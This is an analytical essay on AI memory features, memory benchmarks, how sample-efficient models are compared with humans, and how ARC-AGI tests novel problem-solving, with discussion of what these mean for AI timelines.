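On the other hand, games with hidden rules may make learning harder than it needs to be. Players in these tests had to discover the rules, but an employer can tell an AI editor many of the rules of its job, such as which sponsors to avoid. The tests are more relevant to the part of the job that the employer can't explain.

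The most successful method on Continual Learning Bench kept the whole history in the context window. This is practical for 40 database questions or a dozen forecasts, but not for six months of footage, drafts and complaints.

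## What would it take for an AI assistant to have long-term memory?

An assistant whose history no longer fits in its context window has to store most of it elsewhere and retrieve the parts it needs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a memory feature that does this in roughly the same way. Software selects what to save, stores it, finds what seems relevant to a new message, and adds that to the context window. It may later rewrite or delete what it saved.

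### From a remark to a memory

When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process added in April 2025 that goes through a user's past chats and writes memories without any request. A more capable version followed in June 2026.

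Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours. Since 25 August 2026, it has saved topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude will have the new date in the next conversation. Claude saves sensitive topics, such as health, only if the user turns this on. Otherwise, a user may have to mention a gluten allergy, one of Anthropic's examples, again each time they ask for a recipe.

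These systems mostly save text. Claude keeps short files, one per topic, which the user can read and edit. To search longer records, such as whole chats, a system often also stores vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. "I've given up meat" and "what should I cook tonight?" share no words, but their vectors may be close enough for a search to connect them.

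How the software divides up the text matters. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that storing each message with its reply worked better than storing whole sessions. Reducing everything to bare facts lost too much information overall, though it helped with questions that drew on several sessions. Adding the extracted facts to the search index while keeping the original text raised accuracy by 5.4%.

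ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context is likely to help. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini began to recall past chats for paying users in February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). 9to5Google (2026) reported a year later that free users outside Europe were getting the feature.

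In January 2026, Google also launched a US test version of Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini search Gmail and Photos. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, Gemini can find the booking in their email and check past reservations to see what they like.

The material then goes into the context window with the user's message, and the model reads it like any other text. A person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini's million-token window by orders of magnitude. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) describes Google's solution, "context packing", in which the system selects the relevant pieces and condenses them. Even when a system finds all the right passages, the model may use them badly. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points by laying the passages out more clearly and having the model take notes on them before answering.

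Some systems also revise their memories. ChatGPT is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Deleting a fact is harder because it may be stored in several places. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

### Four things "memory" can mean

Suppose a user called Maria moves from Leeds to Lisbon in March and stops eating meat in May. An assistant might do four different things with this information, and people call all of them memory.

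The simplest kind of long-term memory is recalling a fact, which only requires a good search of past chats. For example, if Maria asks in June which removal company she used, the assistant can find the name in a chat from March.

Keeping track of facts that change is harder. The assistant's records now contain two home cities. It should use Lisbon when Maria asks for a restaurant, but it still needs Leeds if she asks where she was living in January for a tax return. So it has to keep both cities and record when she lived in each. It might also have to infer the move, because Maria might only ask how to register with a doctor in Portugal.

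An assistant could also combine many episodes into general knowledge. Over thirty chats, Maria turns down recipes with long ingredient lists, asks what will keep until lunch the next day, and complains about ham in a vegetable soup. The assistant could conclude that she likes quick dinners that make good leftovers, and that she should ask Lisbon restaurants what is in the soup. Maria never stated either conclusion, so a search of her messages would not find them.

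The remaining ability is to act better because of what happened before. Suppose Maria writes, "Book dinner for Friday, my parents are visiting." She doesn't mention Lisbon or her diet, so the assistant has to recognise that both are relevant. It should choose a restaurant in Lisbon with a good vegetarian main course, without assuming that her parents are vegetarian too. An assistant could lack this ability and book a steakhouse even if it correctly stated Maria's diet whenever she asked.

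### Stale facts, intrusions and false memories

Google warns that Gemini can make almost exactly this mistake. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. In another, it suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from Singapore asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore.

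A memory can also be accurate and up to date but irrelevant. Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or offer only running socks to someone with a marathon coming up.

Other memories were never true. Gemini might infer from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) mentions a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course only because their son plays. Mistakes like these come from generalising. An assistant that stored only what users told it directly would make fewer of them, but it couldn't infer what Maria likes for dinner.

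A false memory can do more harm than an ordinary wrong answer, because it may affect every later chat until someone notices. But corrections last too, so a user who fixes one of Claude's memory files fixes it for all later conversations.

Google doesn't say how often these errors happen. OpenAI has published results from its own tests, which Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives as follows:

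| What OpenAI measured | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The last row presumably covers questions whose right answers change over time, and ChatGPT still got about a quarter of them wrong. OpenAI chose the questions, so the scores are better evidence of improved memory than of how often users run into errors.

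### LoCoMo and its flaws

Outside the companies, the best-known test is LoCoMo, from 2024. The version described in *AMA* (2026) has 1,540 questions about ten conversations, which average 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens each. More than half of the questions require only one fact. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one memory system, MAGMA, scored 70.0%, compared with 48.1% for a model that had the full conversation.

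LoCoMo's conversations are short by current standards. Sixty of average length would fit in a million-token context window, so a system can complete the test without long-term memory. *Chronos* (2026) adds that LoCoMo doesn't test whether a system updates its knowledge.

The marking is unreliable too. An audit by Penfield Labs found wrong answers in the key for 99 of the 1,540 questions, and one AI judge accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found a bug in a version of the scoring code that comes with the memory system Mem0. For 444 further questions, the key is blank and the correct response is to decline to answer, but the code marks every response as wrong. Other questions need guesswork more than memory, such as one quoted in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) whose expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy".

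High scores therefore need checking. The makers of one system, MemPalace, claimed 100% on LoCoMo. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) explains that the system retrieved 50 items per question, in effect the whole conversation. When it could retrieve only ten, it found the right material 60.3% of the time, or 88.9% with a language model re-ranking the results.

### Harder tests

LongMemEval has 500 questions about longer chat histories, which are about 115,000 tokens in one version and 1.5 million in another. The questions test whether an assistant can find details, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, notice when information has changed, and admit when the user never mentioned something. The user often reveals facts indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car.

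In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tried some of the questions on ChatGPT with much shorter histories. It got 58% right, while the same model got 92% when it could read the full histories. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. By 2026, memory systems scored between 68% and 85% on different versions of the benchmark, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026).

Both benchmarks have the weakness that their questions, such as "Where does Maria live now?", show the assistant that it needs to remember something, and even which fact. *MemOps* (2026) notes that benchmarks with categories for updating and forgetting still test those abilities through questions like this.

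In *DolphinBench*, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) replaced the questions with tasks. For each of three invented people, they wrote several years of messages, about 500,000 tokens in total, and had AI agents work through them before attempting 200 tasks. In one task, a startup's chief executive writes that she is out early and wants a small latte for pickup. The agent has to order it from Blue Bottle, because she mentioned months earlier that she still goes there when she is out early.

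To make sure that each task depended on memory, Rathi and colleagues ran it four times with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model had to succeed twice when it had the relevant messages and fail twice when it didn't. When the same model had to find the information in its own memory, its best score was 70.7%. Since it had already done every task with the relevant messages, most of its failures were probably failures of memory.

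The best score came with Mem0, which is made by the company the three researchers work for. But with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 5, a competitor called Honcho did better than Mem0, at 35.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 65.7% with the harness's built-in memory and 59.2% with another memory system, Supermemory, which also raised the total cost from $61 to $346.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to what an employee learns on the job. The history consists of up to 500 records of AI agents working on customised websites, such as an online shop's administration pages, and totals up to 115 million tokens. The 451 questions cover where things are, what each action does, how to do common jobs, which problems keep coming up, and which assumptions don't hold on that particular site. Without the records, the best model tested answered only 14% of the questions correctly.

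The most successful memory system saved the records as files and sent a coding agent to search them. It averaged 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the best conventional retrieval system, but took about two minutes per question. It got less than half of the questions about recurring problems right. Better search might not help much with those, because a coding agent given only the records that contained the answers still got just 52% of them right, compared with 90% of questions overall. The agent seems to have failed to draw the lesson from the evidence it had, though it used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and a larger one might do better.

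### When would memory be a milestone?

An assistant that remembers Maria's address for a year is useful, but it is hardly a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, because a database could do the same. A milestone should require more in four respects.

A test of how long an AI assistant's memory lasts should include the hundreds of unrelated sessions that pile up over the months, because they make remembering difficult. Waiting six months proves little by itself, since notes saved in a text file don't fade.

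The history should also be several times larger than the context window, or the system can just reread it. A million-token window could hold all of one DolphinBench character's messages twice, though the agent's replies also take up space. The largest histories in LongMemEval-V2 would fill such a window 115 times.

The assistant should also update its memory when facts change, including when the user only hints at the change, and remember what used to be true. A human assistant with ordinary notes would be a sensible standard, but neither DolphinBench nor LongMemEval-V2 reports how well people perform.

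Most importantly, memory must improve performance on new tasks. One test would be to compare an assistant that has worked with Maria for six months against a fresh copy that gets a one-page list of current facts about her, using kinds of tasks that neither has done for her before. The list is there so that the experienced assistant doesn't win just because it knows she lives in Lisbon. If it still does better when the copy has the list, it has learned something from those six months that doesn't fit on a page of facts.

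The case that AI assistants largely have long-term memory rests on their ability to recall and track information. In 2024, ChatGPT lost important facts within a handful of sessions. By late 2026, agents could use details from years of simulated messages without being told to look for them, and they succeeded at most of the tasks in DolphinBench. Memory is also widely available. Syracuse University notes that Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free users in March 2026, and OpenAI planned to do the same with its new system that summer. People also forget things and rely on notes, so it would be unfair to require perfect recall.

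Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that the systems have little more than good notes. Transformer compares Claude to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Since March 2026, Gemini users have been able to import their memories from ChatGPT or Claude by asking the old assistant for a summary and pasting it in, as The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* describes. Nobody could pass on six months of an editor's experience in a summary. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for memory storage partly because its tests don't allow such outside help, but whether notes should count is a separate dispute.

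The sceptics have the better case on the question that matters most for timelines, which is whether an assistant gets better at its work with experience. The weakest results in LongMemEval-V2 are on recurring problems, where an experienced colleague should be most useful. Asawa and colleagues found that dedicated memory systems didn't reliably beat a plain record of past tasks. An assistant can remember Maria's address, diet and favourite café without getting any better at planning her week.

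## How much more experience than people do AI systems need?

A human video editor might need a couple of complaints to learn that a channel's owner likes quick cuts. An AI editor that needed two thousand would probably never be worth employing, even if it remembered them all. The AI editor would have much lower sample efficiency, meaning it would gain less skill from the same experience.

Compute efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of computation. Improving it can worsen sample efficiency, the skill gained from a given amount of experience, and vice versa. A system that spent a week analysing each complaint might learn a lot from very few complaints but would use a lot of computation. Cost is separate from both because it also depends on prices and on how many customers share the bill.

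### Words heard and tokens read

A 13-year-old has heard about 100 million words, according to the round figure used by BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The true number may be lower. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the website LessWrong, cites research in which young children heard a few million words a year from adults.

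Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 model on 36 trillion tokens, according to the same essay. At three words per four tokens, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child heard.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people take in about 200 million tokens by adulthood and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference "close to a million fold". Ten trillion tokens would make the ratio 50,000 and 100 trillion would make it 500,000, so a million is towards the top of his range.

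### What the ratio leaves out

A common objection is that evolution has already trained the brain. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, while the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes. But evolution could have supplied a good learning rule or built-in rewards such as curiosity, both of which need much less space.

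Prior knowledge, whatever its origin, makes a large difference to how quickly people learn. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which people played a simple platform game. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and monsters, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20. Most of the disguises made little difference to a reinforcement learning agent on a similar game, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

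So comparing how fast a person and an untrained network learn partly measures what the person already knows. Prior knowledge explains less of the gap when a language model has been trained on trillions of words and still needs a lot of practice to learn one more skill. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. He says AI companies use at least hundreds of experts for each skill, and a model may attempt a single practice problem thousands of times.

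The word count also leaves out everything a child sees. By the LessWrong essay's estimate, the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of data by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 20 terabytes of information, not counting repetition, so by this measure the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

However, people born blind miss most of that data and are just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This suggests that people don't need a huge quantity of visual data to learn quickly, though the senses may still matter, since blind children touch things and move around.

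A model also acquires much more knowledge than any one person. If it matched the knowledge of 1,000 specialists with no overlap in what they knew, the ratio per specialist would fall from 270,000 to 270. Real specialists share a language and a lot of general knowledge, so nobody knows the right number to divide by.

Finally, larger networks need less data, and the brain is very large. It has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, though a synapse may not be equivalent to a weight. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, to work out how much size could help. It predicts a model's loss as

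L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the last two terms are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would reduce the middle term to zero, so the last term could double without making the loss any worse. Since β is about 0.3, doubling that term means dividing the data by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Even infinite size would therefore leave a ratio of about 27,000.

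The law assumes that a model trains on each text once. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the law fits poorly when data is scarce and models train on the same text repeatedly. In their experiments, a shortage of data held large models back more than small ones. That makes model size an even worse substitute for data than Patel's calculation implies.

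### Quick learning after slow training

All these figures describe training. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the documentation once. (ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, tests this kind of speed by counting a system's actions.)

A toddler can learn the word "zebra" when someone points at one. Language models can also learn quickly, from examples in a prompt, but they acquire this ability only by training on a large amount of text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, concluded that 100 million words are too few for robust in-context learning to emerge. They cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanism developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

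The AI editor has already done the slow part of its learning when it starts the job. If it can learn from the owner's complaints in context, it may need only a few of them, and the harder problem is retaining what it learns.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

Sutskever thinks the gap reflects something basic about how models learn. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to do well in situations unlike those met in training. The Decoder (2025) later added Sutskever's clarification to its report on the interview. He said that existing methods would keep producing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

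Some of Sutskever's evidence came from everyday experience. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. Yet similar models did very well on hard tests. He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practising for 10,000 hours, and said models are an even more extreme case. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and Sutskever and Patel both expected that student to have the better career.

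He also answered the objection about evolution. People may see and move well because their ancestors needed to for hundreds of millions of years. But people didn't evolve to write software, so if they learn programming from little practice, they probably have a better general way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was, but wouldn't discuss them publicly.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, agreed in a LessWrong comment that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving car's millions of miles, because the teenager has years of other experience. But he argued that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he thinks, car companies would have used it.

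*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that the computers in cars are too small. Tesla's has room for about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. The paper gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, so even on this optimistic estimate the machine would need almost 600 times as much practice as the teenager.

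The evidence against Sutskever's claim comes mostly from trained models that learn in context. In the text games with invented rules, the leading models improved about as much over a few attempts as the best students did. The Millennium Prize problem that helped change Patel's mind about timelines also counts against the claim, since AI could not have solved it with memorised answers. The solution is good evidence that models can go well beyond their training examples in mathematics, but it is little help in estimating how many examples they needed. Sutskever's claim is still convincing as a description of training, but less convincing about what a trained model can do with a new task.

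### Training on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM contest tests how far better methods can close the gap in experience between AI systems and people. In the main track of the 2025 contest, entrants could train on at most 100 million words, which they could repeat until the model had seen up to a billion words in total. Some models were about as good as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so learning much of English grammar doesn't take trillions of words. Charpentier and colleagues found that the models still fell short of people on broader tests of language understanding.

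Progress from year to year was uneven. The best new entry in that track scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by a version of the previous year's winner. Many teams tried presenting training data in a planned order, but changing the network's design or its training objective worked better.

The 2026 BabyLM contest added a multilingual track, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). In the smallest English track, models train on 10 million words, about what a young child hears in two or three years. The leading model on 8 September scored 42.25, and the best model from another team scored 41.80. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system, developed the leading model.

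The overall score averages nine different measures, so it isn't the percentage of English that the model understands. The separate results show that much is still missing. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten models Yang and colleagues compared scored between 36 and 41, close to the 37.5 expected from guessing.

Other researchers ask how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, after which the benefit faded quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting other text.

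*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reduced this problem by penalizing large weights more strongly and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. It estimates that with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation, these methods would need 5.17 times less data than the standard approach. In a test of extra training on mathematics, they needed 17.5 times less data.

Work in 2026 added to these gains. Xu and colleagues also trained models on copies of the text with random words hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how the best training settings change with a model's size and the number of passes. Combined with averaging, this lowered perplexity by 14% compared with an earlier recipe on 100 million tokens.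 (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.) The experiments in *q0* (2026) started from a model that had learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary reference model did from a billion.

A tenfold saving is large by the standards of the field, but small beside a ratio of 270,000. The savings can't simply be multiplied together, because several of these projects use the same techniques. Most of the projects also use more computation to improve sample efficiency. Baron and colleagues used ten times as much computation for their best result as the earlier recipe needed for its best.

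### Practice in the imagination

Reinforcement learning has improved more dramatically. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar needed about 18 years' worth of human games and 13,300 years of play against itself to reach the top rank in StarCraft II. Newer systems learn to predict how a game will respond to their actions, then practise using those predictions.

The AI system EfficientZero V2 gets about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human on 15 games but failed badly on some that need long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points and the human scored about 70,000. Another system, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the live game. It did much better than earlier methods that used 100 times as much data.

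Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. A person imagining a game of chess isn't taking in much else, so imagined games also use up part of a human lifetime. A machine that plays millions of games in simulation has still practised far more than a person could. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare machines with brains. For a company with only forty complaints from one channel's owner, though, real experience is scarce, and it wouldn't matter how many imaginary videos the AI edited between complaints. However, nobody has built a general simulator good enough for this, and an owner's taste is harder to predict than an Atari game.

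### Three thousand lifetimes of learning

In his comment on the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3×10²³ operations. He expected AI companies to be doing training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. He concluded that if a system learned as efficiently as the best people and used about as much computation as a brain, the result would almost immediately be "vastly superhuman".

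The first assumption is that the brain does about 5×10¹⁴ operations a second, which is Greenblatt's figure spread over 20 years. Nobody knows the true rate. Sutskever said that neurons may do more computation than people think. In a 2021 study, imitating one neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, although much of that complexity may serve no purpose. If the brain does 100 times as much computation as Greenblatt assumed, the training run would equal 33 lifetimes of brain computation instead of 3,300.

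He also assumes that a machine could learn this well without using much more computation than a brain. Current methods can't. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training Llama 3 70B took about 6×10²⁴ operations, or 20 human lifetimes of brain computation, and the model still did not learn like a person. Byrnes thinks much better algorithms exist, and that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the requirement at least 1,000 times higher, because most of the known ways to learn more from each example use extra computation. Greenblatt takes the same possibility seriously and concludes that AI will either be less sample-efficient than people or have to use more computation on each experience.

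Even with the right algorithm, 3,300 lifetimes of computation might not produce 3,300 lifetimes of learning. There is enough text to read, because 3,300 lifetimes at 100 million words each would require about 1% of Qwen 3's training text. Practical experience is harder to collect, especially in jobs where it takes years to find out whether a decision was right. Each additional lifetime of learning might also bring a smaller improvement. But a system that had learned a few dozen professions as well as good practitioners, and that its developer could copy, would probably be enough to transform the economy, even if it were not vastly superhuman.

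### Learning once

Copying is also the main reason AI may not need human-level sample efficiency. Suppose a person takes 500 hours to learn a skill, and a model needs 1,000 times as much practice. That is 500,000 hours, far too many for a human trainee. But the developer has to train the model only once, and if a million customers use it, the practice comes to half an hour per customer.

Patel accepts this argument for common tasks. He says on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training models and still profit, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* goes further, arguing that AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people do. A second copy of a trained model costs only the computation to run it, which may be much less than a salary.

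The argument is weaker for knowledge that only one customer needs. If the skill in the example were pleasing one particular channel's owner, the 500,000 hours of practice would have to come from that owner. Supplying them would take 57 years of nonstop work. Better general editing skills and learning in context would help, but the cost could not be split among a million customers. How much this matters depends on how much of the world's work requires such knowledge. Patel thinks even software engineers regularly face problems that training can't anticipate, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for software engineers would be higher in 2028.

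AI companies may be able to put off such jobs until automated researchers have solved sample efficiency, which Patel says is their plan. Greenblatt expects roughly this order. He thinks AI will make up for its inefficiency with more data, more computation and widely shared training, and will fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. If he is right, human-level sample efficiency would come too late to be much use as an early warning.

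## Can AI systems solve problems of a kind they have not seen before?

A company can make up for a model's slow learning with extra practice only if it knows what the model should practise. A model faced with a problem that nobody anticipated has to work out a method on the spot. This ability is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what a model has already practised.

Suppose the owner of a video channel asks an AI editor for a three-minute chase scene that runs backwards and has no dialogue. The model has probably been trained on silent comedies, chase scenes and films told in reverse, but perhaps never on all three together. Whether this is a new kind of problem or a new mixture of old ones depends on how different a problem must be to count as new, and on what the model's trillions of training tokens contain, which AI companies keep secret. Even a puzzle invented yesterday may closely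 resemble one that a company generated to train its model.

### Skill and intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to get around this in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by separating intelligence from skill. Skill is how well a system does a task. A developer can buy a lot of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more practice, so a program that beats everyone at Go may be useless at any other game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that go beyond its preparation. The core of the formula is

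intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system can't get from its earlier training. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. The full formula also gives more weight to tasks that matter more and averages over different courses of training.

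For example, suppose two editors reach the same standard in an unfamiliar format with a difficulty of 60, in made-up units. Both start with relevant knowledge worth 10. One needs practice worth 10 and scores 60/(10 + 10), or 3. The other needs practice worth 110 and scores 60/(10 + 110), or 0.5. If an editor's training had already covered the format, the difficulty would be near zero, and so would the score, however good the videos were.

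Nobody outside an AI company can calculate these quantities for a commercial model, because its training data is secret. Chollet's series of tests, ARC-AGI, is designed to control them instead. The tasks rely only on "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and basic physics. They use no language or cultural symbols, and test-takers get little experience of each task.

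### Two sets of puzzles

In a typical puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, for example, the second grid might be a copy of the first with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce its partner. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and every puzzle has a different rule. A person needs about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

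Chollet designed the first version of ARC to expose systems that relied on memorised answers, and it did so for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next few years but still did badly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 87.5% in its most expensive setting, at about $4,500 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) regards this as the point at which AI moved beyond pure memorisation. A year later, a newer OpenAI model cost only about $12 per puzzle.

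ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but required more reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. People took about five minutes per puzzle and got 60% right on average, while o3 got about 3%. By December 2025, the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. The next version replaced the puzzles with games.

| Version | Released | What the solver has to do | Early AI score | Later AI score |
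|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few examples | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Combine several rules | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Discover a game's rules and aim by playing it | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first version therefore lasted about five years, the second 15 months and the third less than six months.

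Some of the success on the first two versions probably came from practice. The private puzzles differed from the public ones but were of the same general type. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After that, very little in the private set would be new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* says ARC Prize believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It was given only grids of numbers, with instructions that didn't mention the test or its colour code, but it correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

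Small systems built for the puzzles have also done well. In results from 4 December 2026, four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with systems that run offline. The best reached 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program without a neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. None of these systems could edit a video or write an email. Much of their skill came from their designers, a problem Chollet warned about in 2019.

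### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In one public game, the player has to work out that a container can rotate, that another key dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture shown in the corner. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

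To keep the games different from one another, the designers compared the shortest programs they could write to solve them. If two games each needed 100 lines of code and a single 100-line program could solve both, the games were probably too similar. The designers also made the private games differ more from the public ones than in earlier versions. These steps don't guarantee the games are new to a model, since the designers couldn't search its training data.

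The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. For each level, it is the human baseline divided by the system's number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 gets (20/25)², or 64%. With 40 actions it gets 25%, and with 100 it gets 4%. A system that took 10 actions would get 400%, but the maximum for a level is 115%. ARC Prize stops official attempts at five times the baseline to save money.

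*ARC-AGI-3* misprints its scoring formula as min(1.15, h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system takes. This version would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, gives the formula as min(1.15, (h/a)²), which agrees with the text.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%, but fast play on some levels can make up for slow play on others. A system that scored 115% on each of the last four levels would get 100% for the game even if it was slow on the first. A system can therefore get a perfect score without matching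 people on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize has suggested.

### Who the human is

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. It tested members of the public in San Francisco, paying them for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two completed every level without having seen the game before. So every game is solvable, but most people can't solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

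The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. On the last levels of a hard game, it may come from only two or three people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number of actions, but a single lucky choice could set the standard for a level, so it switched to the median in April 2026. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

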